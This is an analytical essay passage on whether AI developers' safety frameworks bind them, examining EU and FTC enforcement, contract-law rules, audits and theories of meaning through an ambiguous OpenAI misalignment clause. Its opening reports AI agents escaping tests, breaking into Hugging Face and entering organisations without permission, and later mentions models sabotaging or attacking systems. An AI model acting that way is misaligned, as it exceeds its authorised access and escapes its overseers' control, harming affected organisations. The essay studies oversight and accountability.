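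The first cases will probably concern agents that escaped from tests. In October, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the break-in at Hugging Face and about three organisations that Anthropic's models had entered without permission. It had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

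On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Neither company faced a formal case at that point.

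Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Commission officials think the exemption no longer applies to a test once an escaped agent affects people outside the laboratory, such as Hugging Face's users in the EU.

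The Act's text partly supports both sides. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials outside a laboratory, which are very unlike an accidental escape. However, Article 55 expressly covers risks from development, and it would be much less useful if a company could ignore those risks until release. The exemption might also not apply to tests on a model that the company was already selling in Europe. EU courts interpret legislation by its wording, context and purpose, so the Commission's approach is plausible, but they have not yet ruled on it.

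### The test for deception

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat the same promises as statements to consumers. An FTC official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was conducting an industry-wide inquiry into AI developers, as Reuters (September 2026) reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. The inquiry is not an accusation and may have little to do with safety frameworks. But the FTC has long experience with voluntary company policies. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking privacy promises to users, and it reached a settlement that later exposed the company to a $5 billion penalty.

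Under the FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. When a company directs a statement at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. For example, a claim in a medical journal that would mislead a patient may not mislead a doctor.

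A company can be liable for deception it did not intend. If a statement conveys two meanings to reasonable consumers and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one. A developer that calls its own clause ambiguous therefore weakens its defense. Under this rule, even if OpenAI showed that its reading of the misalignment clause was reasonable, it would still have to show that the critics' reading was unreasonable or that its conduct satisfied that reading too.

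Much would depend on the audience. OpenAI addressed its assurances to the public as well as to governments and other developers. A specialist who studies the table of safeguards might notice that the neighbouring column mentions autonomy. Most people would never open the table and would take away only a general assurance that dangerous models come with safeguards. A broken clause could make that assurance misleading without anyone having to decide what the clause means to a specialist.

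Materiality would be harder to prove. The FTC protects consumers, and a business that buys a coding assistant may not care how OpenAI guards against the model internally. But the FTC presumes that express claims are material, as are claims that significantly involve safety. A customer might also reasonably worry about buying from a company whose model could sabotage the company's own systems. Even if the FTC won, a first case would more likely end in an order about future conduct than in a large fine.

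### What contract law would add

Contract law is a useful analogy for disputes over safety frameworks, because judges have spent centuries deciding cases in which people agreed to the same words but meant different things by them. A framework is not normally a contract, though, since it is addressed to nobody in particular and its readers give nothing in return for it.

Contract law starts from what a reasonable person would take the words to mean, not what a party privately had in mind. In 1911 the American judge Learned Hand wrote that the usual meaning would stand even if twenty bishops testified that a party had meant something else. Context still matters, so specialists' words can have a specialist sense. On this approach, OpenAI could rely on the headings and neighbouring columns of its table, but an unpublished intention would carry little weight.

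If the wording still has two reasonable meanings, courts generally prefer the one less favourable to the party that supplied it. Section 206 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, states this rule, and California's Civil Code has a version for cases that other rules cannot resolve. The drafter could have written more clearly, and would otherwise benefit from the ambiguity. The rule fits safety frameworks well because developers write them without negotiation. One drawback is that a company might respond by drafting more cautiously and promising less.

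The Civil Code also has an older rule, in section 1649, for unclear promises. A court must give such a promise the meaning that the promisor, when making it, believed the other side understood it to have.

### Whose meaning prevails?

Section 201 of the *Restatement* covers whose meaning governs when parties dispute a term. If both parties attached the same meaning to it, that meaning governs, even if an outsider would read the words differently. If their meanings differed, one party's meaning prevails if the other knew of it and the first did not know of any different meaning. It also prevails if the other had "reason to know" of it and the first had no reason to know of any different meaning. Otherwise, neither party is bound by the other's meaning.

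A person has reason to know something if the information available to them would lead someone of ordinary intelligence to infer it. A drafter can therefore lose a dispute over meaning without having noticed the misunderstanding. Suppose a company intends a clause to apply only to autonomous models, but readers think it applies to all models with a certain hacking ability. Several readers publish their interpretation, and the company leaves the clause unchanged. The shared-meaning rule does not apply because the two sides attached different meanings to the clause. If nobody at the company read the commentary, the company did not know of the readers' meaning, but it had reason to know. The readers' meaning prevails if they had no sign of the company's unstated limit.

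OpenAI's misalignment clause is a harder case, partly because of timing. Section 201 depends on what the parties knew when they made the agreement, and OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, before Zach Stein-Perlman and Zvi Mowshowitz commented on it. OpenAI's only reason to know how they would read the clause was then the wording, which put other conditions in the safeguards column but left autonomy out. That might be enough, because a careful drafter would expect readers to look for conditions in that column.

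But a framework differs from a bargain that two parties conclude on one day. OpenAI kept the text on its website, invited people to trust it and relied on it at each release. If a court treated each of these acts as a renewed statement, the relevant date could be February 2026, when public commentary was up to ten months old. OpenAI could then use its claim that it had only "recently realized" the problem to deny that it actually knew, but not to deny that it had reason to know.

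The critics must also have had no reason to know what OpenAI meant, which is harder for them to show. The column on harms mentions long-range autonomy, and Stein-Perlman noticed that this might be a condition, so could hardly claim to have had no warning of it. Mowshowitz did not mention it, but OpenAI could say that he had the same words in front of him.

If each side had reason to know what the other meant, neither meaning prevails under section 201. In an ordinary contract, there may then be no agreement on the point. The classic example is an 1864 English case about cotton due to arrive on a ship called *Peerless*. Two ships had that name, each party had a different one in mind, and the buyer did not have to take the cotton.

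A court applying SB 53 could not easily stop there. The Act requires the developer to comply with its framework, and a developer should not escape that duty because its clause was confusing enough to mislead everyone. The court would need to give the clause some meaning, and the rule that unclear wording is read against its drafter would then favour the critics. The analogy therefore supports a fairly strong conclusion against OpenAI if readers had no reason to suspect the autonomy condition. If they did have reason, the conclusion is weaker because it rests on that tie-breaking rule.

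### Can an auditor decide?

An outside auditor could examine documents that watchdogs never see, without waiting for a lawsuit. California considered making such audits compulsory in SB 53. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) lists a section on independent audits in the bill's August 2025 draft, but the enacted version dropped it. SB 53 now requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks and mitigations, and to summarise the extent of any outside evaluation in their transparency reports. It still lets developers choose the evaluators and the questions.

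The leaders of six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. It commits the companies to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, and other press reports say it also provides for an external auditor. The accord is voluntary, so an auditor's finding would not by itself oblige a company to change anything.

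Auditors generally check conduct against criteria that someone else has set. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work outside financial audits, requires those criteria to be reliable enough for different practitioners to reach reasonably consistent conclusions. xAI's limit on dishonesty was nearly reliable enough, although two auditors might have disagreed about which modes had to pass. OpenAI's requirement to "sufficiently minimize" a risk is not reliable enough, and neither is the term "hardened targets".

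An auditor whose criteria are unclear has to interpret them. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report on automated research, it had to decide how much evidence was adequate before it could find Anthropic's evidence inadequate. But METR's view of adequacy did not bind Anthropic. An auditor's opinion usually gets its force from a regulator, a contract or a market, and an auditor has no special authority to impose a contested reading of a framework.

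Companies do not write the accounting standards that apply to them, and financial auditors can take disputes over how to interpret international standards to a separate committee. AI developers, however, write the safety frameworks they are audited against. If an auditor asks what a clause means, the developer can supply its "intended meaning", and the auditor may then certify that the developer complied with it. The certificate would be accurate under that meaning but useless to a reader who had understood the clause differently.

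A regulator could prevent this by making developers publish their interpretation of unclear clauses before an audit period begins. The auditor would apply that interpretation and separately report any clause where it departs from the text's ordinary meaning. This would have revealed the autonomy condition on OpenAI's misalignment clause before GPT-5.3-Codex existed, when critics could have objected to the rule without accusing anyone of breaking it.

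## When drafter and readers disagree, is there one correct reading?

A court can decide a case by reading unclear wording against its drafter without establishing what the clause required. If OpenAI lost a case over its misalignment clause on that ground, it could pay the penalty and still believe it had kept its word. That belief is true or false only if the clause had a correct reading before anyone sued. Some philosophers would look for that reading in the drafter's intention, and others in what a competent reader could work out. An older tradition starts from the expectations that a promise creates.

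### What the drafter meant

The best-known account of meaning as intention is philosopher Paul Grice's *Meaning* (1957), which contrasts spots that mean measles with three rings on a bell that mean a bus is full. The spots mean measles only if the patient has measles, but the three rings mean the bus is full even if the conductor rings them by mistake when there are empty seats. Grice thought this second kind of meaning depends on what people intend by their signals.

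On Grice's account, a speaker means something by an utterance if he intends it to have an effect on an audience, and intends the audience's recognition of that intention to help bring the effect about. The second condition excludes a man who leaves another person's handkerchief at the scene of a murder. He wants the detective to suspect its owner, but he does not mean anything by the handkerchief. In another of Grice's examples, a photograph of a man's wife with her lover would make the husband suspicious even if he came across it by accident, but a drawing of the same scene would persuade him only if he realised that the person who drew it was trying to tell him something.

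The drafters of a safety framework intend readers to believe that the company will apply certain safeguards in certain circumstances, and to believe it partly because they see that the company wants to assure them of it. The circumstances the drafters have in mind determine what they mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* distinguishes this from what a sentence means in general, and says that what a speaker means on an occasion depends entirely on the speaker's intention. Intentionalism about commitments goes further than Grice did, because it holds that a commitment requires whatever its drafter meant. The view is attractive because a voluntary commitment is the developer's own act, so it seems odd that strangers could add to it by reading it differently. The drafter's intention can also supply an answer when readers disagree.

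Even under intentionalism, the drafter's later testimony is not final. According to Grice, people presume that a speaker intends what his words normally convey unless they have a good reason to think otherwise. They also use context to infer, for example, that a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire does not want a bicycle pump. A plan the speaker formulated beforehand counts heavily but not conclusively. People sometimes ask the speaker afterwards, but Grice noted that in very difficult cases, such as a philosopher explaining an unclear passage in his own work, the answer does not come from memory and is "more like a decision".

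OpenAI stated its "intended meaning" ten months after it published the clause, and the statement could reflect either an original intention or a later decision. An employee who remembers writing the clause with autonomous models in mind is reporting an intention. If several employees reread the clause in 2026 and agreed on the interpretation that made most sense to them, they made a decision, though they might sincerely describe it as what the company had meant all along. An intentionalist has no reason to apply that decision to the text of April 2025.

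### Can a drafter mean anything at all?

In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, Humpty Dumpty uses "glory" to mean "a nice knock-down argument" and tells Alice that a word means just what he chooses it to mean. In *This and That*, Michaelson (2013) uses the example to raise the obvious worry that intentionalism seems to let a speaker's words mean whatever he wants. If it does, a developer could announce after a release that by "halt" it had meant "slow down".

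The philosopher Keith Donnellan faced this charge after arguing that someone who says "Smith's murderer is insane", with a particular man in mind, refers to that man even if he did not kill Smith. Another philosopher, Alfred MacKay, objected that this was Humpty Dumpty's theory. Davidson's *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* reports Donnellan's reply that nobody can intend to achieve something by a certain means without believing that the means will work, or at least could. Donnellan added that if he ended his reply with "There's glory for you", his readers would understand him, because by then they knew the story. Humpty Dumpty had given Alice no such help, so he could wish for her to understand him but had no reason to expect it. The Open University makes the same point by distinguishing intending from wanting and choosing.

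Philosophers disagree about how confident a person must be of succeeding in order to intend something. Devitt (2020), in *Three Mistakes About Semantic Intentions*, collects several versions of this requirement. In one place Grice required a person to be sure that he would do what he intended, but in another he required only that a speaker think there was some chance of success. Reinaldo Elugardo and Robert Stainton tie a speaker's intentions to her reasonable expectations about what the hearer can figure out. Under the weakest version, a developer could mean something unusual by a clause as long as it thought a careful reader might notice. Elugardo and Stainton's version is stricter, because outsiders can judge whether the developer's expectation was reasonable.

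Devitt himself rejects the constraint. In his view, a speaker means something simply by expressing a thought, and no audience is required. People mean what they write in private notes, and a bored guest may make a witty remark while hoping that his listeners miss the point. Some writers on literature go further, and Puolakka cites William Irwin as accepting that Humpty Dumpty's words meant what he intended. Devitt is persuasive about notes and jokes, but a developer publishes its framework to assure other people. Even if the drafters can mean something no reader could detect, it does not follow that they have committed the company to it.

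Donnellan's reply deals with a developer that invents a meaning after the event, but it is much less help to readers whom an honest developer has confused. The constraint, as usually stated, concerns what the speaker believes, so a drafter who wrongly thinks his meaning is obvious easily satisfies it.

### Whose intention does a company have?

Grice's account fits one person talking to another. He saw that it fits institutions less well. A red light means that traffic must stop, he noted, but it would be very unnatural to say that somebody, such as the local authority, meant this by it. He still thought that the light's meaning involved some reference to somebody's intentions.

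The OpenAI staff, advisers and leaders who worked on the framework may have had different things in mind, or nothing at all, when they came to the clause on misalignment. The American lawyer Max Radin raised this difficulty about legislatures in 1930, arguing that several hundred legislators were very unlikely to have pictured the same situation when they voted for a statute. A company has fewer people to consult, but counting their opinions may not produce an intention either. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that three people approved the clause and answered three questions about it as follows:

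| | Do safeguards apply only where the harm listed beside them is possible? | Does this harm require long-range autonomy? | Do these safeguards apply only to autonomous models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First approver | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second approver | Yes | No | No |
| Third approver | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not, since anyone who answers yes to the first two questions should also answer yes to the third. A company would find that it had intended the autonomy condition if it polled these people on their reasons, and that it had not if it polled them on the conclusion.

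*Group Agency* (Christian List and Philip Pettit, 2011) analyses such cases and argues that a group can still have coherent attitudes of its own if it has a suitable procedure for forming them. OpenAI has a procedure, because its leadership makes the final decision. This only helps if the procedure produced an answer to the disputed question, and OpenAI has cited no decision from April 2025 about whether the clause depended on autonomy. The leadership may have approved the wording without considering that question.

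One could instead treat the intention of whoever wrote that part of the table as the company's. This is reasonable if the approvers knew what the writer had in mind or deliberately left the matter to that person. If they knew only the text, the writer's thoughts are no more the company's than those of anyone else who worked on the draft. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed that lawmakers need only intend to enact a text as people will understand it under the accepted conventions for reading such texts. OpenAI's approvers could all have shared an intention like that, but to find out what they intended, one would then have to ask how a reader who followed those conventions would understand the clause.

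### What could a competent reader recover?

Readers can sometimes recover a meaning that differs from the dictionary meaning. Davidson discusses the radio writer Goodman Ace, who said things like "Familiarity breeds attempt" and "We're all cremated equal". Listeners understood him easily because the standard meaning was absurd and a similar-sounding word made sense. Readers of OpenAI's framework do something similar when they don't take the phrase "of all severity levels" literally.

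In another essay, Davidson wrote that what a speaker's words mean depends partly on the clues he has given his interpreter, and on other evidence that he "justifiably believes the interpreter has". A speaker can therefore be wrong about what his own words mean. This condition is stricter than Donnellan's because the speaker's belief must be justified as well as sincere. Staff who have discussed a rule for months may find its limits obvious, but they aren't justified in assuming that outsiders know about those discussions. Talmage (1996), in *Davidson and Humpty Dumpty*, asks how far anyone other than the speaker limits what an utterance can literally mean. On Davidson's account in his essay, the interpreter affects the meaning only through the evidence the speaker can count on him to have.

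Many lawyers interpret a text without considering what its author had in mind. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, wrote in 1899 that a court should ask what the words would mean if a normal speaker of English used them in the circumstances. Antonin Scalia, another justice, defended a similar view of statutes in *A Matter of Interpretation* (1997), partly because he thought it unfair to hold people to a law that the legislature intended but did not express. A developer both writes its safety framework and has to follow it, so here the fairness argument protects the people who depend on the framework.

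A developer might object that a public standard exists to protect people who rely on a text, and that hardly anyone relies on a table of safeguards. Stevens (2014) gives a reason to doubt that explanation, which is that English courts interpret a will objectively even if it was kept in a sealed box, where nobody could have relied on it. He also argues that promises and contracts are acts of communication, so a person alone in a dark room can't make a promise just by willing it, and two people who privately intend the same promise haven't made one either.

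Defenders of public meaning have to say who the competent reader is and how much that person has read. A casual reader of OpenAI's table may miss the mention of autonomy that a specialist would notice, and even a specialist can finish undecided, as Zach Stein-Perlman did. Defenders can say that the better-supported reading is still correct, however narrow its lead, but then a company's obligation may depend on a heading or the position of a phrase. Or they can accept that some clauses have no answer that readers can recover.

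### Promises and the expectations they raise

Under a theory of promises, what the promiser owes may differ from what he meant. William Paley argues in *Moral Philosophy* that when a promise has more than one sense, the promiser must keep it in the sense he believed, at the time, that the other person understood it. His example is the conqueror Temures, who promised the garrison of Sebastia that he would shed no blood if they surrendered. They did, and he buried them alive. He had kept the promise in the sense he privately intended, but he knew the garrison had understood him to be sparing their lives, so he was obliged to spare them.

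Temures could defend himself if a promise required only what the promiser secretly had in mind, but not under Grice's account. He wanted the soldiers to believe that they would live, and to believe it because they took him to be telling them so. By Grice's definition, he therefore meant that they would live, though insincerely. Paley and Grice can give different answers in another case. A drafter might intend a clause to cover only autonomous models and hope that careful readers will notice, but realise before publication that most readers will take it to cover every model with a certain hacking ability. If Grice's weaker requirement of some chance of success is correct, the drafter can still mean the narrow rule, but under Paley's rule the company must follow the wide one.

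Paley did not make the other person's understanding decisive either, because a promiser could then have duties he never planned to take on. The 1797 Encyclopaedia Britannica gives the example of a man who hires a messenger and agrees to "satisfy" him on his return. If the messenger insists on three times the usual fee, the employer does not obviously owe it.

Two of Paley's other cases concern unstated conditions. In one, a father hears that his only son has died and promises his fortune to a nephew, but the son turns out to be alive. The promise does not bind the father, because he believed that the nephew also took it to depend on the son's death. In the other, a man promises a candidate his vote, and then a candidate he would have preferred enters the race. He has to keep his promise, because neither he nor the first candidate had thought it depended on no one better standing. For Paley,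 then, an unstated condition counts if the promiser believed that the other side understood it, but not merely because he would have insisted on it if he had thought about it.

Courts adopted the rule. In a North Carolina case on case.law, Hawkins had passed a counterfeit banknote to Anderson's agent. He wanted to prove that, shortly before, he had refused to guarantee the same note to someone else without extra payment. The court quoted Paley and rejected the evidence because Anderson had no way to know what Hawkins secretly intended. It also worried that dishonest people could manufacture such evidence by telling one person one thing and then agreeing to something different with another.

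Paley's rule still favours a careless promiser over a careful one, because someone who never considers how others will understand him may honestly believe that they agree with him. An editor who annotated a later edition of *Moral Philosophy* therefore corrected the rule so that a promiser owes what he had "good reason to apprehend" that the other person understood, even if he failed to apprehend it. The editor added that a promiser is not answerable for a misunderstanding he could not have expected. Story, in *Construction of Contracts Part 19*, cites an 1865 New York decision that uses the same standard, what the promiser "had reason to suppose". This standard is close to the *Restatement* rule and to Davidson's requirement that a speaker's belief about his audience be justified.

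In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that a promise fully binds only when both sides understand it in the same sense. Otherwise there is "no promise, or not a perfect promise". The promiser may still have to satisfy the other person's expectation if most people would have formed it in the circumstances, but Sidgwick regarded this as a duty of justice, not of keeping faith. To find out what most people would expect, he imagined a normal person who follows the customary use of language. He thought anyone who departs from custom without saying so should bear any resulting loss. Where custom is ambiguous or changing, he thought the problem very difficult, "if not strictly indeterminate".

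Sidgwick also doubted that people must either correct or fulfil every mistaken expectation they know about, though he made an exception for expectations that most people would share. This supports the view that a developer isn't bound by a critic's mistaken interpretation just because it read the interpretation and did not reply.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon explained promises through a principle of fidelity. A person who deliberately leads someone to expect a future act, in order to assure them of it, must perform the act unless the other person releases him or he has some special justification. The principle applies only when both understand what is happening. Scanlon proposed weaker principles for expectations raised carelessly. People must take care not to create reasonable but false expectations when others could suffer significant losses by acting on them. If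 they create one anyway, they must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, and a timely warning may be enough.

For Scanlon, a drafter's intention matters because it determines whether he deliberately created an expectation. But a drafter who shows that he did not intend a reading rules out only the strictest duty. He may still owe readers a warning or compensation, whereas a plain intentionalist would say he owes them nothing.

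### Two readings, or one reading with blurred edges

OpenAI called its misalignment clause "ambiguous", which is accurate on the question of autonomy. An ambiguous expression, such as "bank", has two or more definite meanings, whereas a vague one, such as "tall", can have a single meaning with borderline cases. The clause either depends on long-range autonomy or does not, so the dispute is about which rule OpenAI adopted. But the clause also refers to "large-scale internal deployment", and "large-scale" is vague, since even with a single meaning it leaves unclear whether fifty users are enough. Showing which reading OpenAI intended would remove the ambiguity but not the vagueness.

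In *The Concept of Law*, H. L. A. Hart gives the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park, which plainly covers cars but may or may not cover roller skates. Hart called this vagueness "open texture". He thought drafters could not eliminate it, because they cannot foresee every case or decide in advance what they would want in each. An official who misapplies a clear rule makes a mistake, but in an unclear case the official has to choose, and two different choices may both be reasonable. If half of OpenAI's staff used a model every day, Hart would readily call that large-scale. If the model had fifty users, the Safety Advisory Group would be partly making the rule when it decided whether that use was large-scale.

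Ronald Dworkin rejected this view. In his article *Hard Cases* (1975), he argued that a judge who runs out of explicit rules still has a duty to find the right answer, which follows from the principles that best fit and justify the law as a whole. He thought this answer exists even when good lawyers disagree about it. Applying his approach to "large-scale" would mean asking why OpenAI included the limit. If OpenAI included it because wide use gives a model more opportunities to interfere with the company's systems, the model's access might matter as well as the number of users. But Dworkin was writing about legal systems with centuries of decisions to draw on, and a company policy that is a few years old may contain too few principles to single out one answer.

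Epistemicists, of whom Timothy Williamson is the best known, hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. In their view, some exact number of users makes an otherwise identical deployment "large-scale". The way people use the word fixes that number, but the relationship is too complicated for anyone to work out, and slightly different usage would have moved it. If they are right, every vague commitment has one correct reading, but most people find such sharp boundaries hard to believe in. The view also gives a developer little help, because near the boundary the company could break its commitment with no way of knowing.

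Supervaluationists, following an approach Kit Fine developed in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), judge a vague statement by considering every reasonable way to make its words precise. The statement is true if it comes out true on all of them, false if it comes out false on all of them, and otherwise neither. A deployment to ten thousand staff is large-scale wherever one reasonably sets the limit, but the claim that a deployment to fifty is large-scale may be neither true nor false. One odd consequence is that it is true that some exact number marks the limit, because each way of making the term precise supplies one, but it is not true of any particular number that it is the limit.

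### Applying the theories to GPT-5.3-Codex

To compare the verdicts, suppose that OpenAI's account of its intention is sincere and accurate, and that the people who wrote and approved the clause meant it to apply only to models with long-range autonomy. Suppose too that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, as it probably did.

An intentionalist would then conclude that the clause did not apply and that OpenAI kept its commitment. That conclusion would change if a draft or message from early 2025 showed that the approvers had wanted the safeguards for every High model. If they had never considered the question, they would have had no intention on the point, and intentionalism would not give an answer.

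Donnellan's constraint does not overturn this verdict. OpenAI said it had only "recently realized" that its wording was ambiguous, which suggests that its staff had thought the wording clear and expected readers to recognise the condition. Stein-Perlman's footnote shows that an outsider could at least suspect the condition was there. The constraint would count against OpenAI if someone had warned the drafters before publication that nobody would see the condition, and they had agreed but left the clause as it was.

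A defender of recoverable meaning would probably find against OpenAI, because the best-supported reading of the text required a safeguards report on misalignment and OpenAI gives no sign of having written one. A public statement from 2025 would help the company, such as a sentence in the framework's announcement linking these safeguards to autonomous models. Even an authentic internal memo from that time would not help, because outside readers could not have seen it.

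If the drafters were honest, Paley's rule supports OpenAI, because they believed that readers understood the clause as they intended it. Evidence that they knew at publication that readers understood it differently would reverse that result. The editor's corrected rule is less favourable to OpenAI, because the table's layout gave the company good reason to expect the wider reading. OpenAI's best rebuttal would be a trial reading before publication in which most outsiders noticed the autonomy condition without prompting.

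Sidgwick would say that OpenAI had made no perfect promise to readers who understood the clause differently than it did. Whether justice required the company to meet their expectation would depend on how people customarily read such documents. Developers published the first frameworks only in 2023, so there is hardly any custom yet, and this may be one of the cases he considered indeterminate. It would be easier to decide if developers and their readers had an established practice on whether to treat the description of a harm as a condition on the safeguards listed beside it.

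Under Scanlon's principle of fidelity, OpenAI did not owe the wider safeguards, because it had not deliberately led anyone to expect them. It may still have failed to take care, because it explained its reading only with the release, which was late for a warning about internal deployment. How serious this was depends on whether anyone stood to lose much by relying on the wider reading. OpenAI would have owed the wider safeguards if it had wanted the clause to reassure people about every High model and they had understood it that way.

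Dworkin's method leads to much the same reading as recoverability, but for a different reason. The reading fits the whole text and serves the clause's purpose, because it makes OpenAI check for a danger before dismissing it. Dworkin would accept it as the right answer even if competent readers still disagreed. He would have to reconsider if OpenAI had consistently treated the descriptions of harm as conditions in earlier decisions, since an interpretation must also fit past practice.

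One could also apply the supervaluationist test, which counts a claim as true if it holds on every reasonable reading of the clause, false if it fails on every one, and neither otherwise. OpenAI complied on its own reading but not on the other side's, so it is neither true nor false that OpenAI broke its commitment. A single public sentence ruling out either reading would change that.

These verdicts all assume that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, another vague term. A model has such autonomy only if it can carry out an attack without help, and it is unclear whether a reminder to continue counts as help. An epistemicist would say that there is an exact amount of prompting beyond which a model no longer counts as autonomous, whereas Hart would leave borderline cases to the official's judgment. The difference probably does not matter for GPT-5.3-Codex, given its failures in Irregular's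 tests, but it would for a model that completed a serious attack after one or two reminders.

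## Can the same commitment require different things of a developer relative to different readers?

OpenAI's staff read the clause on misalignment as requiring safeguards only for autonomous models, while its critics at the Midas Project read it as requiring them for every model rated High in cybersecurity. Most theories of meaning and promising are meant to determine which reading was right. Someone might argue instead that both were right, because what the clause required was relative to the reader.

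This answer conflates three claims. The first, which nobody disputes, is that audiences understand the same text differently. The second, bolder claim is that the text has a different content for each audience, so two readers who give conflicting accounts of it can both be correct. Philosophers call this content relativism. The third, which is more about ethics than language, is that the developer owes each audience something different.

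When people understand a text differently, it doesn't follow that its content or the duties it creates vary from reader to reader, because some of them may have misunderstood it. Duties can also vary while the content stays the same. Suppose a school promises both the parents and the coach driver that a trip will end by five, and it ends at seven. The school made them all the same promise, but it may owe the driver extra pay and the parents an apology.

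### A billboard with many readers

On the usual view of context, which the philosopher David Kaplan developed, a sentence's content depends on the situation in which someone utters it. For example, "I am wearing red shoes today" is about whoever says it. Egan (2009), in *Billboards, bombs and shotgun weddings*, argues that content can also depend on the recipient's situation, so that a single utterance can convey different propositions to different members of its audience.

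Sweeney's *The utility of content-relativism* describes two of Egan's cases. In one, a man called Horton puts up a billboard that reads "Jesus loves you", and Frank and Daniel each drive past it. Frank seems to learn that Jesus loves Frank, and Daniel that Jesus loves Daniel. In the other, Horton calls out the same sentence to an audience that includes both men. Egan thinks Kaplan's view can yield only a statement about a group, such as everyone Horton had in mind, whereas each man seems to have received a statement about himself.

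A safety framework resembles the billboard, because a company publishes one text for many readers, most of whom it has never met. But these cases may not show that content varies with the reader. Sweeney replies that Horton can have many intentions, one for each person he wants to reach. Kaplan allowed for this when he discussed a speaker who says "You, you, you and you can leave, but you stay". If Horton could not afford a billboard, he could stand at the roadside and shout "Jesus loves you" to each person who passed, and nobody would think that the passers-by determined what he was saying. In Sweeney's view, the billboard is only a more convenient way to do the same thing.

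A 2007 blog post, *Assessment-relativity and pretended dialogs*, rejects both Egan's account and the comparison with shouting. Its main example is an email to Bob and Carol that reads "you are invited to my funeral". Carol's boss isn't invited if he happens to read the email, and Bob is invited even if he never opens it, so the email does not produce a new invitation whenever someone reads it. The post suggests that the sender and the recipients pretend, for convenience, that each recipient is the only one.

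Sweeney and the blog post disagree about how the billboard works. In both accounts, however, the sender determines who the message is for and what it means, and a later reader cannot change either.

The blog post also gives an example of people learning different things from a sentence that has the same content for all of them. Alice points at a tree and tells Bob and Carol that there is a bee hive on it. Bob, who is close to the tree, learns that there are bees near him, and Carol learns that there are bees near Bob. Readers of safety frameworks routinely learn different things from the same text in this way. An engineer may learn from a clause requiring a safeguards report that she has a report to write, and an investor may learn from it that a product could be late, though the clause has the same content for both.

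### Is "sufficiently" like "you"?

Even if Egan is right about "you", a content relativist still has to show that the disputed words in safety frameworks behave the same way. "You" refers to whoever the speaker is addressing, so its meaning includes a rule about the audience, while the meaning of "sufficiently" does not. A safeguard has to be sufficient for some purpose, but OpenAI's framework supplies that purpose, which is to minimise the risk of severe harm, so the reader's own purposes don't affect what "sufficiently" means there.

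Cappelen and Lepore, in *A Tall Tale*, describe two tests for words whose content depends on context. One test is whether another person can report the sentence by repeating it. If Sarah-Jane says "I went to Ottawa", Rich cannot report this by saying "Sarah-Jane said that I went to Ottawa", because "I" refers to Rich when he says it. The other test is whether true statements from different contexts can be combined. "Yesterday John left" and "Yesterday Bill left" may both be true when said on different days, but "Yesterday John and Bill left" may not be true on any day.

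"Tall" is different because if someone with giraffes in mind says that Rudolf is tall, a listener who doesn't know what kind of animal Rudolf is can still correctly report that she said Rudolf is tall. Cappelen and Lepore also think people can truly say that Mount Everest, the basketball player Kobe Bryant and the Empire State Building are all tall. They conclude that the content of "tall" does not depend on context.

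By these tests, "sufficiently" is in the same class as "tall". A watchdog, a government minister and an OpenAI engineer can all correctly report that OpenAI promised safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The tests are controversial. Cappelen and Lepore admit that many of their colleagues find it obvious that "tall" depends on context and think any argument to the contrary must be flawed. But those colleagues usually hold that "tall" depends on the kind of thing under discussion when the speaker uses it. If "sufficiently" works the same way, its content depends on the developer's situation when it wrote the framework, and a reader's situation still makes no difference.

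Content relativism fits the clause on misalignment even less well. OpenAI and its critics disagree about whether a phrase in one column of a table limits the safeguards in the next column. No word in the clause refers to different things for different readers, the way "you" refers first to Frank and then to Daniel as each drives past.

### Can one sentence make many promises?

Cappelen and Lepore take a narrow view of what sentences mean but a broad view of what people say by uttering them. They write that "no one thing is said" by an utterance. A speaker says indefinitely many things, which depend partly on the situation of the people who later report her words. On this view, a newspaper could correctly report that OpenAI promised to keep dangerous models under control, even though its framework contains no such sentence, and a lawyer could correctly report something much narrower.

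That fairly describes how people talk about safety frameworks, but it is a poor guide to what a developer owes. Cappelen and Lepore accept that a speaker can assert things her sentence does not imply, and even things incompatible with it. This does little harm in a loose report, because the reporter can go back to the exact words if the speaker objects. But it would be strange if a company acquired a duty because a journalist had paraphrased its framework.

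The view also helps a company less than it might seem to. If a developer made several promises with one sentence, it must keep them all, so it cannot answer someone who relied on one of them by pointing out that it kept another.

Cappelen went on to defend content relativism using examples of instructions, orders and laws, according to *Cappelen, Content Relativism, and the “Creative Interpreter”* (2013), a reply that finds problems in his argument and suggests repairs. These examples are closer to a safety framework than a billboard is, because people who give orders or make laws expect others to apply them later, in situations nobody has foreseen. Content relativism differs from relativism about truth, the view that the same claim can be true for one person and false for another. Cappelen co-wrote a book against that view, according to Filosofisk supplement's *An Interview with Herman Cappelen*.

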